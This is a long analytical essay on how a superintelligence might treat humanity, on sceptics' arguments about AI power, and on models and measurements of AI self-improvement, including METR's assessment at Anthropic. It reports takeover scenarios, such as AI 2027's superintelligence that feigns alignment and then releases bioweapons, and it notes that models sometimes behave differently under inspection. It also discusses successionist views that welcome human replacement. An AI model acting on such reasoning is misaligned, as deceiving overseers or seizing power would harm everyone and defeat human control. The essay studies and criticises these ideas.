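Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, because they could run faster, need less to live on and have more intense pleasures. Suppose the energy that supports one person could support a thousand digital minds, each as happy as that person. A superintelligence that cared only about total happiness would take the energy from the person and give it to the digital minds.

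Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Total happiness would be just below its maximum, and humans could be very rich because the economy would be much larger than today's. But a strict maximiser of happiness would not accept even this loss. People might therefore be safer with Christiano's AI, which cares about them only slightly, than with one that follows a demanding moral theory without exceptions.

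Chalmers similarly thinks it would be unclear whether humans would survive under an AI that valued human existence only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life. Dung accepts in a footnote that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and says we probably ought not to resist in that case. Many people would instead take such a conclusion as evidence that the moral theory was wrong.

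People might also be unable to tell whether the machines had any welfare. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, argues that people may soon reasonably disagree about whether some AI is a person or falls far short of one. Treating it as a person might sacrifice real human interests for something with no interests worth the sacrifice, but refusing to might do it a terrible wrong. He thinks the problem is even harder for AIs with superhuman minds. A superintelligence could claim that its experiences were a thousand times richer than ours, whether it was sincere or just wanted more resources.

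### Upbringing, successors and cosmic neighbours

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", once headed research at Yudkowsky's organisation. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he accepts that a brilliant mind with stupid values is possible in theory, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do.

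But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, which may explain their warmth better than their intelligence does. Goertzel's other argument is stronger. He says people will build superintelligences as "mind children" that start out with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans, rather than pick minds at random from all possible ones. He thinks how they turn out will depend on their design, owners and early work, so he wants thousands or millions of people to share in building and governing them. This argument doesn't need moral convergence, but it does need training to pass on human values reliably, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny it can do. Goertzel doesn't claim that good results are guaranteed.

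In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a conscious superintelligence might judge humanity. He compares its arrival to alien spaceships reaching Earth in 2040 after intercepting all our broadcasts. He proposes eight principles the superintelligence might follow and says how confident he is in each.

| Principle | What it would mean | Confidence |
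| --- | --- | --- |
| "Recurprocity" | A superintelligence treats humans as it hopes its own successors will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | More conscious beings are more moral | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | It makes finer moral distinctions, for example between one human and humanity as a whole | High |
| Increasing diversity | The good ones are better, and the evil ones worse, than people can imagine | High |
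| Insurance | It preserves other species in case they have qualities it can't replace | High |
| Precaution | It protects any being that might be able to suffer | High |
| Bloodline | It favours its makers or its relatives | Low |
| Gradualism | It puts its own needs above those of less conscious beings | High |

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list, and that his confidence levels are subjective and meant mostly to invite discussion. He has low confidence that more conscious beings are more moral, which is the closest idea on the list to moral convergence. He has high confidence in gradualism, although it would work against humans whenever they and the machine wanted the same resources.

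Recurprocity is close to Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", and it has the same problem that troubled Vinge. Treating humans kindly does not obviously make a successor kind. A superintelligence that designed its own successor could directly give it respect for older minds. A successor designed by somebody else might never know or care how its predecessor had treated humans. The principle makes more sense if successors learn from records of how earlier AIs behaved, much as today's AIs learn from human writing.

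Van Belle also thinks a superintelligence might value human experiences it couldn't have itself, such as enjoying a meal or having a broken heart. But he warns people to be humble about this, because humans value rhinoceroses for their horns.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that a superintelligence might exist alongside a "cosmic host", his name for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale. These could include advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation, other superintelligences or a god. Their preferences or agreements might amount to norms for everyone else, and he thinks we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that follows those norms.

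If those norms protect weak local species, humans would benefit. But Bostrom also says that caring only about humans and other life on Earth, or insisting that human norms always win, may be objectionable and unwise. So a good cosmic citizen might sometimes decide against us. *What can we say about the cosmic host* criticises the idea for relying on poorly supported assumptions, for example that aliens and superintelligences would be rational and think in similar ways.

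### Replacement as a good outcome

Successionists accept, and sometimes welcome, a future without humans. Moravec, who saw robots as humanity's children, is an early example. A more recent one is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online supplement to their book. Sutton imagines that AIs take over and kill everyone, and asks, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He points out that humans succeeded earlier forms of life, and calls it arrogant to think that ours should last forever.

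The supplement also repeats a New York Times account of a conversation between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of favouring his own species over digital life.

Neither argument shows that replacement would be good. Species have always died out, but that doesn't make extinction desirable. And an AI with no feelings might win a competition for resources just by being better at getting them.

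Chalmers mentions a better reason, which is that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, replacing humans with greater minds could be good overall, even though it would be bad for the humans. Daniel Faggella, who hosts *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* on the interview series The Trajectory, asks his guests, including Singer, what would make a successor "worthy". This is a more demanding form of successionism because it implies that some successors would not be good enough.

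Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and they want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably create nothing that anyone could value. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with conscious beings.

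Soares illustrates this with a parable. An AI burns all life on Earth for fuel, then does the same to young alien civilisations around other stars. It uses the energy to fill galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are extremely complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it had itself taken apart long ago.

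The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity is valuable in itself. It also explains why people who love diversity should not give all power to a mind that doesn't, since that mind could prevent every other civilisation in its part of the universe. But it doesn't show that a successor would turn out like the one it describes, which depends on the claim that training produces strange goals. If Goertzel is right that AIs will inherit much of what humans care about, their civilisation might be well worth having. Even so, a successionist who cares what the successor is like has the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares not to build one before understanding how to choose its values.

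### The people already alive

Many people think it would be wrong to kill eight billion people to make room for a successor, even if the successor really would be wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares support building minds that surpass humanity, but they compare killing everyone who gets in the way to the behaviour of a supervillain. Moravec's comparison with children supports their view, because parents expect their children to outlive them but not to kill them.

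The objection is weaker if nobody dies early. Humans might dwindle over centuries because they chose to have fewer children, or they might turn into something else. Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, perhaps by gradually replacing their brains with computer hardware. Nobody would then have to choose between humans and their successors, provided that each person was still the same person afterward, which Chalmers considers a difficult question.

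Even someone who cares only about total welfare, and who might argue that a vast and happy future outweighs the deaths of everyone now alive, has little reason to hurry. By Ord's estimate, waiting a century would lose only about one part in fifty million of the reachable universe. If the wait raised the chance of a good successor by even a thousandth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be hundreds of times the loss, as long as waiting did not make some other catastrophe more likely.

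## The sceptics' case: intelligence is not power, and change is slow

How a superintelligence would treat people matters only if somebody builds one and it becomes powerful. Sceptics doubt one or both. Most of them expect AI to remain a tool, or to change the world slowly enough for people to correct what goes wrong, so they are not relying on a superintelligence to be kind.

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about this in public in the autumn of 2026. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, but Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he thinks debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers but still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material.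 Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

### Is there a scale of intelligence?

Pinker first argues that people who expect doom treat intelligence as an amount of power. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, then extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it needs knowledge of the world that only observation and experiment can supply.

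If he is right about mechanisms, there may be no single scale on which a machine could far surpass us. Even if there were one, his point about observation would hold. The cleverest possible mind could not work out whether a new drug damages the liver if it had spent its whole life in a locked room.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

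He also argues that there is something like a single scale of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates, and something like it in birds. Comparisons between species also support the common-sense view that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without much specific training in these skills.

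This is good evidence that mental abilities tend to rise together, but weaker evidence about the limits of those abilities. Cars with stronger engines usually accelerate faster, climb better and tow more, so someone could calculate a general factor for cars, but no increase in it would make a car fly. Comparisons between generations of AI are also harder to interpret because developers work on many skills at once, so the skills could improve together without sharing a common cause. The skills that improved without specific training are therefore the more interesting part of Alexander's evidence.

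Alexander also points to Pinker's record of predictions. He says Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that current models could not say how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that AIs could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Since then, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially.

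Pinker guessed wrong several times about which problems language models would be bad at. These mistakes don't refute his view of intelligence, since every mind could still be a mechanism with limits. But they make the view less reassuring, because anyone who relies on AI being bad at certain problems has to know which ones.

### Engineers test what they build

Pinker also argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that AI is like other technologies, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. In one doom scenario, an AI that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it to care about drowning people. Pinker thinks such a system would be bad at its job. In his view, weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and engineers are unlikely to forget to include it.

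He supported this with a remark by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Russell, who worries a great deal about AI, meant that safety should be a normal part of AI work, and he didn't think it already was.

The history of engineering partly supports Pinker. Flying became very safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what had caused it. But this works only if people notice the failures and survive them. AI models, unlike bridges, also sometimes behave differently when they are being inspected. If Soares is right about hidden faults, the first serious accident might leave no engineers alive to learn from it.

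Pinker's argument for relying on testing is much stronger if AI improves gradually, because weaker systems would then probably show milder versions of the faults that more capable ones would have.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) also quotes Pinker's complaint that his opponents start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. A conclusion that needed five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, would be only 33% likely. This is a fair warning about detailed stories, but a conclusion that several different stories lead to can be more likely than any one of them. Alexander's argument about the GPT models also needs very few steps to reach superhuman AI, though it needs more to reach a catastrophe.

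### Pinker's November reply

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the darker version, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It gives them cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way.

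Pinker points out that 2027 was only six weeks away, and that the authors had called it the most likely year when they published. But the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so a peaceful 2027 would not refute that part.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, summarises more of Pinker's reply. In its account, Pinker repeats that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir, and dismisses Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". He also argues that AI's need for chips and electricity that humans produce is a kind of insurance against an apocalypse.

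This insurance holds today, because an AI that killed everyone this year would soon stop working with nobody to run the power stations or replace broken chips. But the AI in *AI 2027* attacks only after it has its own factories. Alexander expects people to hand over that kind of power, and companies would have ordinary commercial reasons to do it. The insurance would then end at about the same time as the protection people get from having something to trade. It also wouldn't stop an AI from taking control while keeping the people it needed at work.

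Robbins complains that the two men agree about most things. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree about the nature of the machine, and another group of sceptics starts from the same question.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, not a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

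Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages that move at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products and applications. *Adoption* is the decision to use them. Whole industries then have to reorganise before the technology makes much difference. They expect the last stages to take decades, however fast invention moves.

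Electricity is the standard example of slow change. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not gain much from electric power until around the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Medicine shows that adoption can be slow for good reasons. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a large hospital, it missed about two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could warn doctors about patients they were already treating.

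Even when people adopt a technology quickly, the number who have tried it is a poor measure of how much it has changed their work. One survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. That share of working hours is surely higher now.

These delays protect people from some dangers better than others. A hospital has to wait for trials, training and insurance, but a criminal who wants to break into its computers does not. An army at war might not wait either. An AI trying to seize power would need access to the right machines, which it could get long before most companies had reorganised around AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect slow economic change, but a weaker reason to expect no takeover.

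Narayanan and Kapoor also think that comparing AI with unaided human ability is a mistake. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but can do far more because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI acting alone and people who have AI. They prefer to ask how much power a system has, meaning how far it can change its surroundings, and think people can limit that power even in a very capable system. *The Ezra Klein Show* titled an October 2026 interview with Narayanan *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

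This is a useful correction to comparisons between a machine and an unaided person, but it becomes less convincing as the person contributes less. A chess player with a modern program can beat any grandmaster, but mostly by playing the program's moves. If a general always follows an AI adviser because ignoring it loses battles, the general is only formally in command. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, which would help only if those people understood what they were approving.

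Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view more than they have changed it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. It also warns that readers who adopted the view because they found GPT-5 disappointing may have misunderstood it. The thesis is mainly about how technology and society affect each other, so one model's performance, whether weak or strong, doesn't confirm or refute it.

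In a joint article in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything that people can do. They also agreed that an AI of that kind would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. This narrows the dispute a lot, and much of what remains is about whether and when such an AI will arrive. *AI as Normal Technology* deliberately does not look that far ahead, and compares the attempt to somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution trying to predict computers.

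Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone could agree that slow change is the median and still believe, as Alexander does, that AI has at least a one in five chance of killing everyone. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how much to do about the less likely cases. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient to many kinds of harm. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

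### Problems where more intelligence buys little

On some problems, the best possible performance is hardly better than what people already manage. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old. Similarly, a program that sorts a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so no new method of this kind could improve on its worst case by more than about 3%.

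Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way. Small differences grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the present eventually ruins the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless after five doublings. The forecast is then good for ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, which would add only about 20 days.

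The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. A cleverer forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't make them more accurate by thinking. This makes Pinker's point about observation more precise.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many important problems are like this and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since roughly matched the best human forecasters. This could mean that the limit is not far above human skill, or that AI is still improving and will surpass them. Another year or two of results should show which is true.

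The writer Richard Hanania, who discussed the question with Pinker by email, has argued more broadly that intelligence has diminishing returns. He had pictured an AI pursuing world domination through ordinary politics, where intelligence helps only up to a point. Hanania reports that the most important objection from his readers was that killing people is easier than controlling them, so an AI could bypass politics and find a way to kill everyone, or threaten to.

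The objection applies generally to claims that there is a low ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. A powerful mind can often choose which problems to solve. A casino owner can't predict a fair roulette wheel, but doesn't need to in order to make money. Gorillas are no safer from humans because humans can't forecast the weather a month ahead.

### Where AI has already passed people

The idea that human ability is close to the limit has held up poorly in several fields. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, gives the example of the board game Go. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. People had studied the game for more than two thousand years and were still far from the best possible play.

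Go is an easy case for AI because the rules are complete and a program can play itself millions of times. Predicting protein shapes is harder for Pinker to dismiss, since proteins are part of the physical world. Bensinger and colleagues say that there, too, AI spent little or no time at the level of the top experts before it passed them. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known of these programs, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Pinker was right that the machine needed observations, although it learned far more from them than any person had.

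AI has now surpassed people in parts of mathematics too, with the proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Williams, it has also found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. In mathematics and software, as in Go, a computer can check an answer quickly, so an AI can try an idea, see that it fails and try another without a laboratory.

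So Pinker's limit matters most where evidence arrives slowly, as in medicine or politics, and much less where computers can generate the evidence themselves. Software security is one such field. Banks, hospitals and power grids all run on software, so an AI that was superhuman only at finding software flaws could do great damage without knowing anything new about biology or people. That would not necessarily give it control, since an AI that could shut down a power grid might still be unable to run one.

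### Speed and direction

Williams divides the view that sceptics oppose into three predictions: AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of these developments, but not on their direction. Self-improvement might be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the changes more gradual than predicted.

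He calls his own position responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic admits that AI is improving fast, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. He counts Pinker and Narayanan as examples, although Alexander would presumably object to Pinker.

One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. The superintelligence view predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within the next few years, so it should start with a low probability and need strong evidence.

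Some of that evidence arrived in July 2025, when AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025. If a rival view had given it a 50% chance, the result should have raised the odds on that view about 22-fold (50 divided by 2.3). Anyone who had thought the rival view 20 times less likely than the forecasters' should then have considered the two about equally likely.

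A single contest can't prove that much, because a forecaster could be badly wrong about mathematics and right about hospitals. But Williams mentions other evidence on the same side. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario for how AI would develop up to 2026, and it has held up surprisingly well.

Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He concludes that sceptics have to allow that their opponents might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. Even if the sceptics are right about speed, most people who are now young will live to see a change that takes forty years instead of four.

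Of the sceptics' claims, those about what AI could not do have held up worst since 2019. Language models stopped failing at simple sums, and deep learning, the method behind them, kept advancing despite some critics' claims that it was hitting a wall. The claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea is harder to test, but it has become less plausible. Bostrom's definition only requires a mind to be far better than people in nearly every field, and AI is far better in a growing number of fields.

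Claims about the world around AI have held up better. Doctors still need trials to learn whether a drug works, the weather is still chaotic, and most organisations still take years to change how they operate. Nobody has seen whether those delays would persist if an AI could do nearly everything people do, including running trials and reorganising companies.

The delays that sceptics describe are shortest in AI research, because the people who invent the tools are also the first to use them and don't have to persuade another institution, such as a hospital, to adopt them. Thorstad still doubts that AI could keep improving itself quickly. If he is right, slow change becomes much more likely.

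## Whether AI can rapidly improve itself: models and measurements

How fast AI can improve itself matters a lot for whether superintelligence would be the decisive event, and much less for how it would treat people. Good's and Chalmers's arguments depend on each generation of AI being able to build a better one. A superintelligence without serious rivals is much more likely if one project's AI can improve itself faster than anyone else can catch up. Pinker's case for relying on testing is much stronger if AI improves slowly.

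MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of technological progress in a decade does not depend on AI improving itself. The arguments about what a superintelligence would want don't depend on it either, although people would keep their bargaining power for longer if AI improved slowly.

### The simplest model

Let *I* be an AI's ability at AI research, and suppose the AI does all the research on its own successors. The simplest model of self-improvement is

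dI/dt = k Iᵃ

The left side is how fast ability grows, *k* sets the overall pace, and *a* determines how much faster progress gets as ability rises. The table uses a starting ability of *I* = 1 and *k* = 1 per year.

| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

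The exponent *a* represents whether the returns to research rise or fall as the field advances. With *a* = 0.5, the first doubling of ability takes 10 months and the second takes 14. With *a* = 1, every doubling takes about 8 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. With *a* = 1.5, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second takes 5, and later doublings keep getting shorter, so ability grows without limit as time approaches the two-year mark.

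People who use this model expect the equation to stop fitting before ability becomes infinite, and the dispute is about how far ability would rise by then.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows where the exponent comes from in recent economic models. These models, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use, allow for duplicated work and for discoveries getting harder to find. Economists write λ (at most 1) for how strongly progress responds to extra researchers, and β for how quickly discoveries get harder. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, which is always below 1.

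If AI does the research, more efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. This added labour raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β, so progress in software can accelerate if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and by the time efficiency has risen tenfold, its percentage growth rate is 58% higher than at the start. If β is instead 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate is 37% lower. A modest error in measuring β can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

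Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, since the number of AI researchers grows while their quality stays the same. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the strong claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond any human's. Most of the paper argues that such growth would not last.

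He argues first that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The usual reply is that the chip industry hired those researchers, and density kept doubling. AI labour could grow much faster than the number of chip researchers did. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, it could grow 25-fold in a year, but that includes buying many more chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, the extra labour has to come from better software, so whether the objection holds depends on whether λ is greater than β.

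His second objection is that the part of research that is hardest to speed up can hold back the rest. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as ever, research would go only ten times as fast. Defenders of an intelligence explosion reply that AI might learn to do the last 10% too. Ord notes that even if it never did, people would face a decade of human-speed progress every year, with many of the same dangers, although the growth curve would keep its ordinary shape.

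The third objection is that computing has physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and faster computers need more electricity and more expensive factories. Growth must therefore stop somewhere, but the limit may be far above the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses tens of millions of times as much. Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI might hit first, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He thinks an explosion might stall well below the best possible intelligence, so people should not assume that the resulting AI would be perfectly rational.

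Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess. But chess ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale. As Ord explains, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which is a problem both for Thorstad's argument and equally for anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from a graph.

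Thorstad makes a good case against growth that keeps accelerating for a very long time, but he says less against a short burst. If AI research went ten times as fast for two years and then hit a ceiling, he would be right about sustained acceleration, but the burst might still have produced a superintelligence.

### Is computing power the limit?

Much of the argument about bottlenecks concerns computing power. In a software-only explosion, AI improves its own algorithms while the number of chips stays about the same. But researchers have to test new algorithms, often by training models with them, and this takes chips.

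Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 and the computing power for experiments doesn't change. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, research goes no faster. If labour and computing power are equally important and each can partly replace the other, research goes ten times as fast (the square root of 100) under a common assumption in economics. If labour could fully replace experiments, research might go about 50 times as fast.

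In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to try to find out which of these is closest to the truth. One of their methods implied that labour substitutes well for computing power. The other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments have become, implied that it hardly substitutes at all.

Those who expect a software explosion answer that tireless AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them on small models and stop the failures early. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Sceptics reply that some methods work on small models but fail on large ones, so large-scale tests are eventually necessary. Both points are true, and data collected before AI did much of the research can't show which matters more.

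### The time between generations

Ord's main addition to the theory is that a feedback loop takes time. People or AIs have to design, train and release a new system before it can contribute, whereas in the equation above, ability rises continuously and every gain helps immediately.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If a new generation arrives only once a year, ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still extraordinarily fast, but ability is finite at every date, and would be however large the gain from each generation. Ord proves that ability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generations get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time.

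In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AI researchers that double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on these computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. But if no doubling can take less than a month, computers are only 32 times as fast after 46 and a half months. After that, their speed doubles every month, or increases about 4,000-fold a year.

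The feedback loops in AI have very different lengths. Ord says that developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking method takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions in seconds. He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly because they improve only a small part of the system. He finds it plausible that automation would shorten the generations and make growth accelerate for a while, and that growth would then settle into a much faster but steady exponential before finally leveling off.

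Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether one happens depends on the returns to research at every later level of ability. An exponent of 1.5 today might fall below 1 once the easy gains are gone, and one of 0.8 might rise when AI takes over the last step people were doing. Even growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which looks explosive, would not reach infinity at any date if the pattern continued. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

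### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

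METR bases its public estimate on an index that combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

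AI progress can accelerate without AI causing it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence on three of four measures of an earlier acceleration, which seemed to come from models that reason step by step before they answer. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident growth in training compute does not explain the more recent acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

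Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help most with Thorstad's objections.

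Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's staff would, if anything, put the date earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

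### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubled progress means AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

She starts from the fact that models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power is still growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important for finding better algorithms, which means labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find, so her final estimate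 is roughly tenfold.

The squaring is the least reliable step. For a speed-up of 2.5, labour must increase only about fourfold if it is twice as important as experiments, but about sixteenfold if experiments are twice as important. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

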